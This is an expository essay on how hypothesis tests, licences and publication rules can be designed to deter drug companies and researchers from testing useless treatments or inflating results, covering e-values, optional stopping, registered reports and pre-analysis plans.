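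The size of the test serves here to deter companies from testing useless drugs. Tetenov's slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017) point out that null hypotheses therefore "do not get tested". If the rule works, the regulator approves no useless drugs, even though the test would pass one in twenty of them if they were tested.

The model also gives a reason for the usual practice of limiting size first and then looking for power, which statisticians have struggled to justify. For a regulator who weighs the harm from approving bad drugs against the benefit lost by refusing good ones, a one-sided 5% test makes sense only if the harm counts 102 times as heavily as the lost benefit, as Tetenov (2014) notes in an earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*. A regulator who guards against the worst case and ignores how companies respond would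 never approve anything, because any other rule sometimes lets a harmful drug through. If the regulator accounts for their response, the worst case under a size of *c*/*b* is that nobody applies, which does no harm. A stricter test is just as safe but rejects more good drugs.

A regulator with definite beliefs about the drugs that companies might propose would be more lenient, letting in some slightly harmful drugs in exchange for approving good ones more often. As the share of bad proposals approaches 100%, the best test approaches size *c*/*b*. Regulators can't easily learn this share, because the companies they deter never apply.

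### Repeating the trial in secret

Suppose the company with the useless drug runs one trial after another, hides the failures and submits the first success. With a 5% test it needs 20 trials on average. At $50 million each, these cost $1,000 million, which is what approval is worth. If the company instead gives up after ten failures, it has a 40% chance of approval, worth $401 million on average, but it runs about eight trials on average, which also cost $401 million. No strategy for repeating trials makes a profit on average, because each trial costs $50 million and has at most a 5% chance of winning an approval worth $1,000 million.

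The regulator therefore doesn't need to know how many trials the company ran. Being able to deny the hidden trials doesn't help the company, because it still paid the full cost of each one.

The calculation changes if the company can get new results without paying again. Suppose one $50 million trial measures ten independent outcomes, and the regulator approves the drug if any of them is significant at 5%. The company still has a 40% chance of approval, worth $401 million, but now pays only $50 million. To deter the company, the regulator has to limit the chance that any result in the trial leads to approval if the drug doesn't work. This chance is the size of the full-data test, and a pre-analysis plan of the kind Kasy and Spiess propose limits it.

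Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, apply the same reasoning to studies that test several claims. They find that corrections for multiple tests are appropriate to the extent that research costs don't rise with the number of hypotheses. Suppose each of ten claims is worth $1,000 million if it passes. If one $50 million study tests all ten, each needs to pass at the 0.5% level, as in a Bonferroni correction. If each claim needs its own $50 million trial, the 5% level is strict enough. By the same arithmetic, a study that costs $30 million to set up and $20 million per claim costs $230 million in total, so each claim needs to pass at the 2.3% level.

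### Paying for evidence

Tetenov's regulator has to know what approval is worth to a company. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing the trial, and an effective one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company loses $5 million on average by testing a useless drug, so it has no financial reason to run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company makes $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

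In this model, a regulator grants a company a licence to earn up to an amount that depends on the evidence. The company picks a formula for the licence from a menu, pays for the trial, and receives the licence that the formula gives for its results. The regulator wants to ensure that a company with a useless drug cannot expect to profit, so under every formula the average licence for a useless drug must be no more than the cost of the trial.

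This condition leads to *e-values*, which are non-negative numbers calculated from the data that average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the payout on a $1 bet against the null, at odds that are fair or worse if the null is true. For example, a $1 bet that pays $20 if a result is significant at 5%, and nothing otherwise, returns $1 on average when there is no effect.

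Other e-values rise smoothly with the evidence. One is the likelihood ratio that Neyman and Pearson used to rank data sets. For an effect of 2.5 standard errors and a $50 million trial, it gives these licences:

| Test statistic | e-value | Licence to earn up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | $2 million |
| 1 | 0.54 | $27 million |
| 2 | 6.5 | $326 million |
| 3 | 79 | $4.0 billion |

Any safe licence formula divided by the cost of the trial is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null, so it is an e-value. Conversely, any e-value multiplied by the cost is a safe licence. E-values therefore describe every contract of this kind on which a null claim cannot profit. Bates and colleagues also prove that these are the only contracts that protect a regulator who knows nothing about how many drugs are useless.

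The regulator can offer the whole set by letting the company propose any formula, then checking that its average under the null is no more than the trial's cost, *c*. If the market for the drug is worth *R*, the company has no use for a licence above *R*. It does best with an all-or-nothing formula that pays *R* if the likelihood ratio is high enough, with the cutoff set so that a useless drug passes with probability *c*/*R*. This is Tetenov's test, but the company chooses it, so the regulator doesn't need to know *R*. With a $50 million trial, a company with a $1 billion market picks a 5% test, and one with a $10 billion market picks a 0.5% test. If the second company chose the 5% test, its licence would be capped at $1 billion and it would lose nine tenths of its market.

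Bates and colleagues assume that the regulator receives the trial evidence as it came out. Even if a company secretly repeated the trial and reported only the best result, it could not expect to profit from a useless drug, because the largest of several licences is never more than their sum, and that sum averages no more than the total cost of the trials. But the company must choose its formula before seeing the data, as with a pre-analysis plan, or the protection fails.

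### Companies that are unsure of their drug

Companies rarely know that a drug is useless. Tetenov's draft shows that the *c*/*b* rule also works for companies that are unsure, provided that the data are normally distributed and the value of approval doesn't rise more and more steeply with the quality of the drug. Otherwise, a small chance of a very valuable drug can make it profitable to test one that is probably harmful. For example, if approval is worth nothing for a harmful drug, 1 for a useless one and 10 for a good one, and a trial costs 0.5, the rule allows a test that a useless drug passes 50% of the time. A company that thinks its drug has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being good then expects a profit of 0.34. A regulator who counts a harmful drug as a loss of 1 and a good one as a gain of 1 expects a loss of 0.06.

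Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, ask what share of approved drugs could be useless when companies are unsure. Their starting point is that paying for a trial reveals something about a company's beliefs. If a trial costs 50, approval is worth 1,000 and the test has a size of 1%, a company that thought its drug had less than a 4% chance of working would not enter. From this limit Shi and colleagues work out the highest possible share of useless drugs among approvals:

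| Size of the test | Highest possible share of useless drugs among approvals |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 49% |
| 5% | 100% |

At Tetenov's 5% significance level, a company's decision to test a drug reveals nothing about whether it works, and every approved drug could be useless. If approving a useless drug does as much harm as approving an effective one does good, the regulator has to lower the level to about 2.6% to be sure that approvals do no harm on balance.

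These figures are for companies that care only about average profit. Risk-averse companies need better odds, so the regulator can use a looser test and still deter them. A company whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth would refuse to test a useless drug at any test size below 14% if it had $200 million in the bank, but only below about 5.2% if it had $10 billion. A threshold just strict enough to deter small companies would therefore still make it worthwhile for large ones to test useless drugs.

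Shi and colleagues allow each company one trial and assume that the regulator sees the result. If companies could secretly repeat trials, more useless drugs would pass, but the share of useless drugs among approvals would stay under the paper's ceiling if every trial cost the same, because each new trial is a new decision to enter. With a 2.5% test that has 71% power, for example, a company that thinks its drug has an even chance of working would run up to three trials before giving up. A useless drug would then pass 7.3% of the time instead of 2.5%, and useless drugs would make up 7% of such companies' approvals instead of 3%, still far below the 49% ceiling. With a 5% test, a company with any hope for its drug would keep running trials, so every useless drug it tested would eventually pass.

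### Choosing a trial, or a contract

Companies also choose how large a trial to run. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), a trial has a fixed cost and a cost for each participant, and the company knows how effective its product is. A larger trial helps the company if the product is effective. If the product is no better than the existing treatment, extra participants add cost without any benefit, so the company runs the smallest trial the regulator allows.

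Hossain and colleagues prove that there is a critical size below which no ineffective product enters. This size equals the cost of the smallest permitted trial divided by the revenue from approval. A regulator never gains by being stricter than this, because a stricter test excludes no more bad products and loses some good ones. These losses are easy to overlook if the regulator looks only at how often it rejects effective products. When it loosens a strict test, companies start to submit barely effective products, which often fail, so that rejection rate can rise even though more effective products reach the market. The model assumes that companies submit all their data, and Hossain and colleagues say that it discourages p-hacking only to the extent that collecting data is costly.

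One test for everybody is still a compromise, because some companies have much better reasons for confidence than others. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, offer a menu in which each contract combines a threshold, a cost of entry and a reward. Suppose approval is worth 1,000, and companies can choose between a 1% test that costs 50 to enter and a 5% test that costs 150. If an effective drug has an effect of 2.5 standard errors, the expected profits are:

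| Company's belief that its drug works | 1% test, cost 50 | 5% test, cost 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 351 | 428 |
| 20% | 72 | 51 |
| 0% | −40 | −100 |

Confident companies pay more for the lenient test, doubtful ones take the strict test, and a company that knows its drug is useless stays away. The choice reveals what the company believes, so the regulator can apply the test that suits each kind of company. Shi and colleagues prove that such menus can do as well as a regulator who knew every company's beliefs from the start, at almost no extra financial cost. The regulator must control costs and rewards as well as thresholds. If rewards are fixed, a menu may not separate every kind of company. They also assume that companies cannot alter the results, as when a study is preregistered or an outside party verifies the data, so a company's only strategic choices are whether to enter and which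 contract to take.

### Trials that run in stages

Optional stopping, or ending a trial when the results look good, can push the error rate of an ordinary 5% test well above 5%. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) designs contracts that allow optional stopping without rewarding useless drugs. The contracts use an *e-process*, a running score that is a valid e-value whenever the company stops.

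Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. The score starts at 1. Each patient who recovers multiplies it by 1.4, and each who doesn't multiplies it by 0.6. If the drug is useless, the two multipliers average to 1, so the expected score stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the drug raises the recovery rate to 70%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 40 patients on average.

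Chugg and colleagues prove that, when the company collects its reward once, at the end, useless drugs cannot profit under any stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. The regulator can also pay in instalments, for example by letting the company sell to a few patients early on. These payments must fit within a budget equal to the entry cost. A useless drug reaches a score of *a* with probability at most 1/*a*, so a payment at that score uses at most 1/*a* of its value from the budget. With a budget of 50, the regulator can offer 1,000 at a score of 20. If it first offers 200 at a score of 10, that uses 20 of the budget, and the remaining 30 buys only 600 at a score of 20, for a total of 800.

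The company pays only an entry fee, however many patients it tests, whereas a staged version by Bates and colleagues charges for each round. The contract prevents the company from gaining by one kind of p-hacking, stopping when the results look good, but only if every patient counts towards the score. If the company could leave out patients who did not recover, nine recoveries would take the score past 20, and a useless drug would produce nine recoveries in about 18 patients.

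### What regulators would have to know

All these models need cost figures, and most also need profit figures. Tetenov divides the average cost of a drug's late-stage (Phase III) trials, $119.2 million, by the average profit from an approved drug, $802 million, to get a test size of 14.9%. The profit figure is actually the average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study found to be about equal to profits. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which sell about 5.5 times the average, the test size falls to 2.7%. Tetenov concedes in his slides that such data do not exist for individual drugs.

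Bates and colleagues assume that the trials cost only $50 million in total, because a company that was bluffing would choose cheap, small ones. They then estimate what a placebo would earn on average under three simplified versions of FDA practice:

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
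| Two significant trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One significant trial out of two | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The standard in the bottom row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. Selective reporting would add nothing under this standard, because the regulator already accepts the better of two results.

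Judged by costs alone, Tetenov's 15% threshold is probably too lenient, because the relevant cost is that of the cheapest trial the regulator would accept, as Hossain and colleagues' model implies, not the average trial. But the relevant profit is what a useless drug would earn once approved, which nobody observes directly. It is probably below the average profit, because insurers may pay little for the drug and patients may sue, so a looser test might still deter companies from trying useless drugs.

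Using rough public figures, Hossain and colleagues find that a critical size of 5% is about right for drugs with typical revenues, and they put it between 10% and 20% for a cancer drug that earns $5 billion. But their fixed costs include research and development, with a median of about $650 million for cancer drugs, and this cost deters a company only before the money is spent. Bates and colleagues describe a "seemingly infinite supply of abandoned drug candidates", and a company that already owns one has only the trials left to pay for.

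Under Tetenov's rule, a company also gains from appearing to spend more, since higher spending earns it a more lenient test, so the regulator needs proof that the money was actually spent. Tetenov's draft includes an extreme case in which companies know exactly how good their drugs are, and good drugs earn more than useless ones. The regulator could then approve any company that spends as much as a useless drug would earn, without looking at the data, because only companies with good drugs would spend that much.

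With the licences of Bates and colleagues, the regulator does not need to know profits but must be able to cap them, and the FDA does not cap profits. Governments can adjust the payoffs in other ways. Tetenov reads the US Orphan Drug Act as an attempt to lower the cost of developing drugs for rare conditions (*c*) and raise the reward (*b*) without changing the conventional test.

Academic research fits the theory least well. An economist with an existing data set can run another regression in minutes, so *c* is close to zero while the reward, usually a publication, is not. The test size needed to deter worthless claims is then also close to zero, and hardly any true finding would pass at that size.

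## How much manipulation should a journal tolerate?

Fees and trial costs do little to discourage weak claims in academic research, but an editor controls how much the chance of publication depends on the result. Readers have time for only a few papers, so the editor prefers surprising ones, which rewards analysts who make their results look surprising.

### Which results deserve attention

In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) work out which findings an editor should publish when nobody manipulates the results. Readers choose an action, such as a dose or a tax rate, that should match an unknown effect, and their loss is the square of the difference between the two. Each published paper also takes attention that readers could have given to something else.

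Suppose doctors expect a new blood pressure pill to do nothing, with a standard deviation of 2 points around that belief. A trial with a standard error of 2 points is exactly as uncertain as they are, so doctors who read it move halfway from zero to the estimate. Reading about an estimate of *X* lowers their expected squared error by (*X*/2)². If a paper's attention cost is 4 squared points, the editor should print only estimates of at least 4 points in either direction. In general, with a prior mean of μ₀, a prior standard deviation of σ₀, a standard error of *S* and an attention cost of *c*, the editor prints a result when

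|*X* − μ₀| ≥ (1 + *S*²/σ₀²)√*c*.

Unlike a significance test, which it resembles, this rule measures how far a result is from what readers already believed, with a cutoff that depends on how valuable their attention is. A result with a test statistic of 4 can therefore be worth very little. In a huge trial with a standard error of 0.2, it means a fall of 0.8 points, which shifts the doctors' beliefs by about 0.8. In a tiny trial with a standard error of 20, it means a fall of 80 points, which the doctors mostly disbelieve, so their beliefs again shift by about 0.8. With a standard error of 2, it means a fall of 8 points, and their beliefs shift by 4.

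A null result changes nobody's action, so it isn't worth publishing. Frankel and Kasy find an exception when another noisy study is coming, because publishing the null result keeps readers from overreacting to that study. In the pill example, even a perfectly precise null result would save at most 1 squared point this way, which is less than the attention cost of 4.

Selecting which results to publish can bias the published estimates even when analysts are honest. Frankel and Kasy prove that published estimates are unbiased for every true effect only if the chance of publication does not depend on the estimate. If the pill has no effect and the journal prints only results with a test statistic beyond 1.96, every 95% confidence interval it prints will exclude the true effect of zero. Frankel and Kasy accept this bias to make published findings more relevant. Frankel told the American Economic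 Association that if someone has to decide where readers look, "there actually is a benefit of highlighting the surprising studies".

### What a cutoff does to analysts

In *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, Jagadeesan and Viviano extend their main model by adding an analyst who sees the honest estimate and can bias it before reporting. Biasing the estimate takes time and hurts the analyst's reputation, in proportion to the size of the bias. Readers take the published number at face value. The editor knows that analysts manipulate but cannot see by how much, and commits to a publication rule in advance.

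Suppose each point of bias an analyst adds to an estimate takes away half the benefit of publishing it. The analyst will then add up to 2 points to get published. If the editor publishes only studies that report an estimate of at least 4 points, every analyst with an estimate between 2 and 4 will report exactly 4, which is slow p-hacking. The journal then publishes 48% of studies instead of 16%, and two thirds of those it publishes should have been rejected.

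The editor can remove the motive by replacing the cliff with a slope. Let the chance of publication rise steadily from zero at 2 points to certainty at 4. An analyst with an honest estimate of 3 then faces these choices:

| Reported estimate | Chance of publication | Cost of the bias, as a share of a publication's value | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
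| 4.0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Each extra point of bias raises the chance of publication by 50 percentage points, but this benefit exactly equals the burden of adding the bias, so the analyst gains nothing by manipulating. However, the journal has to publish half of all 3-point results, which don't merit publication.

The editor can print fewer of them by moving the whole slope up. In this example, the chance of publication under the best slope rises from zero at about 3.4 points to certainty at about 5.4. Results between 3.4 and 4 still get in occasionally, because rejecting them all would create a cliff at 4 again. The drawback is that an estimate of 4.5, which deserves publication, now has only a 55% chance if the analyst reports it honestly.

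The editor should let some manipulation through here. If the analyst with 4.5 points reports 5.4, the journal is certain to publish the paper. Doctors then move 0.45 points too far, which adds 0.2 to their squared error. Publishing an honest 4.5 is worth 1.06 squared points after subtracting for the attention the paper takes up, so a 55% chance of publishing it is worth 0.58. Certain publication of the inflated figure is worth more, at 0.86, because the harm from a bias grows with its square and small biases do little damage. Jagadeesan and Viviano prove that the best rule always has this shape, and that its cutoff exceeds the honest one by less than the largest shift an analyst would find worthwhile.

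The table compares several rules for the pill trials. The last column is the average reduction in doctors' squared error per study, minus the cost of attention. Printing nothing scores zero.

| Publication rule | Share of studies printed | Share of printed results that analysts manipulated | Share of printed results with an honest estimate below 4 | Net gain per study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 4, manipulation impossible | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0.52 |
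| Cutoff at 4 | 48% | 67% | 67% | −0.21 |
| Slope from 2 to 4 | 30% | 0% | 47% | 0.33 |
| Cutoff at 6 | 16% | 78% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Slope from 3.4 to 5.4 | 15% | 56% | 7% | 0.50 |

An editor who ignores manipulation does worse than one who publishes nothing. The best rule recovers nearly all of the loss, although analysts have inflated more than half of the results it accepts. A simple cutoff at 6 does nearly as well and doesn't require a lottery to decide which studies get in. Analysts will inflate their estimates by up to 2 points, so this cutoff admits all and only the studies with honest estimates of 4 or more.

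### How much depends on the assumptions

Analysts on the slope are indifferent between honesty and manipulation, and the theorem assumes that they then do whatever is best for the editor. Under this assumption, those with estimates below 4 report honestly, those just above 4 inflate, and the best rule in the table gains 0.50. Real analysts have no reason to behave this way. The rule would gain 0.48 if all analysts on the slope reported honestly, and 0.40 if they all inflated to 5.4. Tolerating manipulation therefore adds very little here, and most of the gain comes from the higher cutoff and the slope.

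The case for a slope also depends heavily on the assumption that readers are naive. If doctors knew how analysts behave and discounted results accordingly, then under a plain cutoff at 4 they would read a reported 4.0 as about 2.9 on average. The journal would still lose 0.11 per study, because most of the damage comes from wasted attention, which scepticism cannot recover. With a plain cutoff at 6, doctors would read a reported 6.0 as 4.8, and the journal would gain 0.51 per study. That is more than the best rule for naive readers achieves, so in this example an editor with sophisticated readers can use a higher plain cutoff instead of a slope.

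The editor also has to know how much analysts lose by manipulating. If an analyst gives up 40% of a publication's value for each point of bias, and the slope raises the chance of publication by 50 percentage points per point, everybody on the slope inflates to the top. Analysts surely differ in how much they lose, so no single slope makes all of them indifferent to inflating. The loss must also be proportional to the size of the bias. If analysts lose almost nothing from the first small adjustments and much more from later ones, every analyst on the slope will inflate a little.

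Jagadeesan and Viviano consider a fixed cost to the analyst of completing any study, honest or not. If this cost is 30% of a publication's value, analysts won't submit results with less than a 30% chance of publication. The slope then attracts fewer weak results, and the best cutoff in the example drops from 5.4 points to 5.2. Manipulation itself could also carry a fixed cost, such as a guilty conscience. If any bias at all cost the analyst 20% of a publication's value, the editor could safely have a small cliff, where the chance of publication jumps by up to 20 percentage points.

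### An estimate from medical journals

Jagadeesan and Viviano fit the model to about 800,000 test statistics from medical and pharmaceutical journals, which Head and colleagues collected in 2015. They infer the cost of manipulation from the heap of results just above the usual cutoffs. Undated slides for *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* give this comparison:

| Rule | Share of studies printed | Share of printed results that analysts manipulated | Average bias, in standard errors |
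|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 1.96, no manipulation | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| Cutoff at 1.96, with manipulation | 58% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Best rule, certain publication at 2.64 | 25% | 45% | 0.11 |

The journal publishes the same share of studies under the rules in the first and last rows, and 5% of the studies it publishes under the best rule have a test statistic below 1.96. The figures imply that analysts would shift a result by at most about one standard error, which happens to match the pill example.

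The exact cutoff is much less certain than the shape of the rule. The July 2025 draft of *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* uses the same data as the slides but puts the cutoff for certain publication at 2.26 instead of 2.64. For a journal that now uses a 1% test, the draft raises the cutoff from 2.33 to 2.63. Under the best rule, the journal publishes more papers in the draft but fewer in the slides. The cutoff rises further when manipulation is easier, so a different estimate of how easy it is would explain the gap between 2.26 and 2.64.

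That cost is hard to estimate. Analysts who redo a study until it succeeds don't create a cluster of results at the cutoff, so the method misses them and probably overstates the cost. The slides also assume that the 36% of studies that go unpublished all have insignificant results, and that the 27% with preregistered designs are free of manipulation.

### When the honest design costs too much

Jagadeesan and Viviano show that, despite the harm manipulation does, it can be a mistake for an editor to accept only studies that rule it out, such as experiments with a pre-analysis plan. This is because the analyst pays for the experiment and the editor can reward it only with publication.

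An honest pill trial has a 16% chance of clearing the cutoff at 4 points. If running it costs the analyst more than 16% of what a publication is worth, the analyst won't start. To get the trial done, the editor has to promise a better chance, which means printing weaker results:

| Cost of the experiment, as a share of a publication's value | Cutoff the editor must offer | Net gain per study |
|---|---|---|
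| 16% or less | 4.0 points | 0.52 |
| 20% | 3.6 points | 0.50 |
| 30% | 2.9 points | 0.37 |
| 40% | 2.4 points | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.9 points | −0.14 |

The alternative is a study of the same precision that uses existing data, costs nothing to start and is open to manipulation. The editor gains 0.50 from it under the best rule for manipulable results. Requiring the experiment is therefore no longer worthwhile once its cost passes about 20% of the value of a publication, and above roughly 45% the editor would be better off with no study. The general proof gives a much more cautious condition. It guarantees that the manipulable study is better if the experiment's cost reduces the editor's gain by more than the square of the analyst's largest worthwhile shift, but this condition is never met in this example.

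The comparison favors the manipulable study by assuming that it is as precise as the experiment and has no bias except what the analyst adds. Studies without random assignment often have other biases, and including these in the model as extra noise would lower the 0.50.

Jagadeesan and Viviano have in mind a current practice in some drug trials, which replace the placebo group with past patients from medical records, called a *synthetic control group*. Fewer patients have to be recruited, but the analyst can choose the comparison group after seeing how those past patients fared. In their slides, Jagadeesan and Viviano suggest that journals may do better by publishing such studies in fields where trials are very expensive, but only under a different publication rule from the one used for experiments. Accepting them at the ordinary 1.96 cutoff brings back the problem in the second row of the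 medical table.

A less wasteful way to keep analysts willing to run studies would be to reward the results that the journal rejects. Jagadeesan and Viviano propose a registry of unsurprising results, which takes up none of readers' attention but earns the analyst some credit. If the pill trial costs half the value of a publication and the cutoff stays at 4, a registry entry has to be worth about 41% of a journal article. Analysts who fall short would then gain less by manipulating their results to reach the cutoff, and the largest worthwhile shift would drop from 2 points to 1.2. But hiring committees would have to value an entry that nobody reads at two fifths of an article, and the model includes no reason why they would.

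### Accepting papers before the results exist

The easier it is for analysts to manipulate results, the less a journal can let the chance of publication depend on those results if it wants to deter manipulation. If analysts could bias a result without effort or risk, the journal could remove the motive only by making the chance of publication the same for every result.

Some journals already do this with *registered reports*. Referees judge the question and the analysis plan before anyone collects the data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. Frankel and Kasy show that only this kind of rule keeps published estimates unbiased. It also solves the supply problem, since an analyst with an accepted plan no longer risks paying for an experiment that is never published.

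Results-blind review burdens readers because the journal prints every trial. In the pill example, the average trial lowers doctors' squared error by 2 but uses up attention worth 4, so printing every trial loses 2 squared points per study. If that attention were worth 1 instead of 4, printing every trial would gain 1.0, compared with 1.36 for an ideal cutoff without manipulation. Results-blind review works well when attention is worth little or readers know little, but poorly when the journal has to be very selective.

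An editor can still select on precision, because a study's standard error does not indicate whether the treatment works. Frankel and Kasy find that the best results-blind rule accepts every study with a standard error below σ₀√(σ₀²/*c* − 1), where *c* is the attention cost. In the example, this limit is about 3.5 points when *c* is 1. When *c* is 4, the limit is zero and the editor should accept nothing.

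By the slides' figures for medicine, the average study has a value of 1.28 and an attention cost of 1.67, both in squared standard errors, so accepting every study would be a loss there too. But Jagadeesan and Viviano chose the attention cost to make 1.96 the right cutoff for honest research. Anyone who thinks journals are too selective should also think the assumed cost is too high, so the calibration can't show whether they are.

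Results-blind review has been discussed in theory more than it has been tried in practice. The journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried it for a special issue, asking for manuscripts that did not mention their results. Findley, Jensen, Malesky and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, report that the journal received 19 manuscripts and published three. Referees paid much more attention to theory and research design, but they and the editors had trouble deciding in advance what a null finding would mean. Few qualitative scholars took part.

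Frankel and Kasy name the *Journal of Development Economics* as an adopter of registered reports, and the July 2025 draft by Jagadeesan and Viviano lists it with the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* among journals that commit to publish a study based on its plan. Both journals still print ordinary papers, so authors can choose either route. Authors who expect a dull result or run an expensive experiment gain most from an early commitment to publish, while those confident of a striking result can risk ordinary review.

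Having both results-blind and selective journals may be better than making every journal the same kind. Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, considers a publication system in which different outlets serve different functions. A reader who wants an unbiased record could go to the results-blind outlets, and a busy doctor could read a selective journal, knowing that its estimates tend to be too high.

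## Can findings outside the plan still count?

A journal that accepts a paper based on its analysis plan must still decide how to treat any unplanned findings. The strictest policy is to ignore them, but many economists who write such plans think this wastes too much evidence.

### What a binding plan costs

In *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, Olken (2015) calculates how many regressions a complete plan would have to specify. Suppose a paper has a main table and ten follow-up tables, each of which can come out positive, negative or zero, and the question behind each table depends on the result before it. The plan would have to set out 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible regressions. Real plans are long even though they cover far fewer possibilities. The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment team wrote a 159-page plan for a 50-page paper, and by 2020 it had registered ten more plans totaling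 368 pages.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *In Praise of Moderation*, add that researchers have to write the plan at the worst moment. A government may be willing to try out a programme only during a short window, so time spent on the plan leaves less for checking the survey or the randomisation, which nobody can fix once the experiment has started. They say some researchers respond by simplifying a promising experiment or dropping it, and they expect young researchers and those with little money to suffer most.

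A binding plan also excludes unexpected findings. Olken repeats a joke by the economist William Easterly in which Columbus has to register his voyage in advance. Evaluators find that sailing west had no effect on reaching the Indies. His discovery of America doesn't count because it wasn't in the plan, and his funding ends.

The standard reply is that analysts can report unexpected findings as exploratory and test them in a new trial with its own plan. Olken doubts that there is enough money for such trials outside medicine. In 2014 the US National Science Foundation had $102 million for all of social and economic science, while the National Institutes of Health had about $30 billion. Most follow-up trials will never happen, so the exploratory result is often all the evidence a decision-maker will get.

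A better way to reduce the labour of planning is to finish the plan while looking at *blinded* data, as Olken recommends. These data contain everyone's outcomes but not who received the treatment. The analyst can see which variables are badly measured, and can assign imaginary treatments at random to learn how large the standard errors will be, without using up any of the sample. The decision-maker must be able to verify that someone else held the list of who was treated, which is easier in a drug trial than in a social programme. An analyst who notices that the pupils in a tutoring scheme look happy, and adds happiness to the plan, has in effect seen a result. Research teams also need the unblinded data to check that a programme is running properly, and few social scientists can afford a separate team for that.

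### Plans that inform without binding

Humphreys and colleagues propose that analysts write detailed plans without being bound by them. Before analysing a field experiment on development aid in Congo, they drafted a complete mock report of its findings using made-up treatment assignments. They favour this much detail because medical registries cover treatments and outcomes but leave analysts free to choose covariates, subgroups and statistical models later. A third party would host the plans, and journals would require them. The main benefit would be communication, because readers could tell a genuine test from an exploration.

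Banerjee and colleagues also see the pre-analysis plan (PAP) as a record of intentions, but they want it short. If a plan lists fifty hypotheses and half of them fail, readers may miss that the five important ones held up. They suggest that analysts publish a separate "populated PAP", which reports every registered result or explains why it is missing. Analysts would then write the paper around what they learned. Banerjee and colleagues would want a more detailed plan when someone involved has a stake in the answer.

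Banerjee and colleagues give the example of an after-school programme meant to reduce arrests. The registered analysis finds no clear effect, but the programme appears to work once the analyst controls for neighbourhood. They would let the analyst report the new estimate next to the registered one, with labels, so that readers can judge how much the result depends on the extra control.

Findings outside the plan can count only if the decision-maker can see the plan, its date and all the registered results. The decision-maker must also give unregistered results less credit, or analysts have no reason to follow the plan. Banerjee and colleagues say that readers should treat unplanned results like those of any study without a plan. That is reasonable for a reader trying to learn something, but too generous for a regulator who accepts either kind of result. Suppose the regulator tests the registered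 result at 5% and sets a stricter threshold for unregistered results, so that the error rate from searching is also 5%. A useless treatment then has two routes to approval. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the regulator would have to divide the 5% between them, which makes the registered test harder to pass.

### Replication as a substitute

Coffman and Niederle (2015) doubt that pre-analysis plans are worth much when other researchers can repeat the experiment (*Pre-Analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*). According to Strømland's *Preregistration and reproducibility*, they argue that plans do little to raise the chance that a significant finding is true, and that beliefs soon converge on the truth without them.

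Here is a made-up example of how this can happen. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true. Without a plan, the analyst picks the best of ten independent tests and gets a significant result 40% of the time if the claim is false and almost always if it is true. With a plan, the analyst runs one test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Each replication is also a single test of that kind, and all of them succeed.

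| Evidence so far | Chance that the claim is true, without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | 22% | 64% |
| Original and one replication | 82% | 97% |
| Original and two replications | 99% | over 99% |

The plan matters a great deal at first and hardly at all after two replications.

Strømland replies that readers also need to know how large an effect is, and that selective reporting misleads replicators about its size. In his example, a treatment raises a success rate by 8 percentage points, and the original experiment has 100 people in each group, which gives it a power of about 20%. If researchers report only significant estimates, the average published effect is 17.8 points, 2.2 times the truth. A replicator who trusts that figure and wants 80% power will recruit about 250 people in total, when detecting the true effect with that power takes 1,225. The replication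 then has a power of only 24%. A failed replication lowers the odds that the claim is true by almost four fifths if its power is 80%, but by only one fifth if its power is 24%.

If the original experiments were large enough to have 80% power, published effects would be only about 13% too big, and Strømland agrees that plans would then add little. He thinks the low-power case is closer to reality, citing estimates that published effects in economics are inflated by a factor of two or more. Replicators could also protect themselves by assuming that the true effect is half the published one, though this would require about four times as many participants.

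Replication can therefore replace plans where experiments are cheap to repeat, as in many laboratories. It is a poor substitute for a plan in a large field trial, for the budgetary reasons Olken gives. The decision-maker also has to verify that the replicators would have reported a failure. If they are free to choose among several analyses, their successes are subject to the same selection as the original result.

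### Correcting for the reason the analyst strayed

Sarfati and Vilfort consider an analyst who reports every registered result and then, in good faith, wants to add another. The usual confidence interval for the added result can still be wrong, because readers see it only when the data happened to prompt it. Sarfati and Vilfort propose that the analyst state the condition under which they would have added the result. They call the data sets that meet this condition the *deviation set*, and they calculate an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time within that set.

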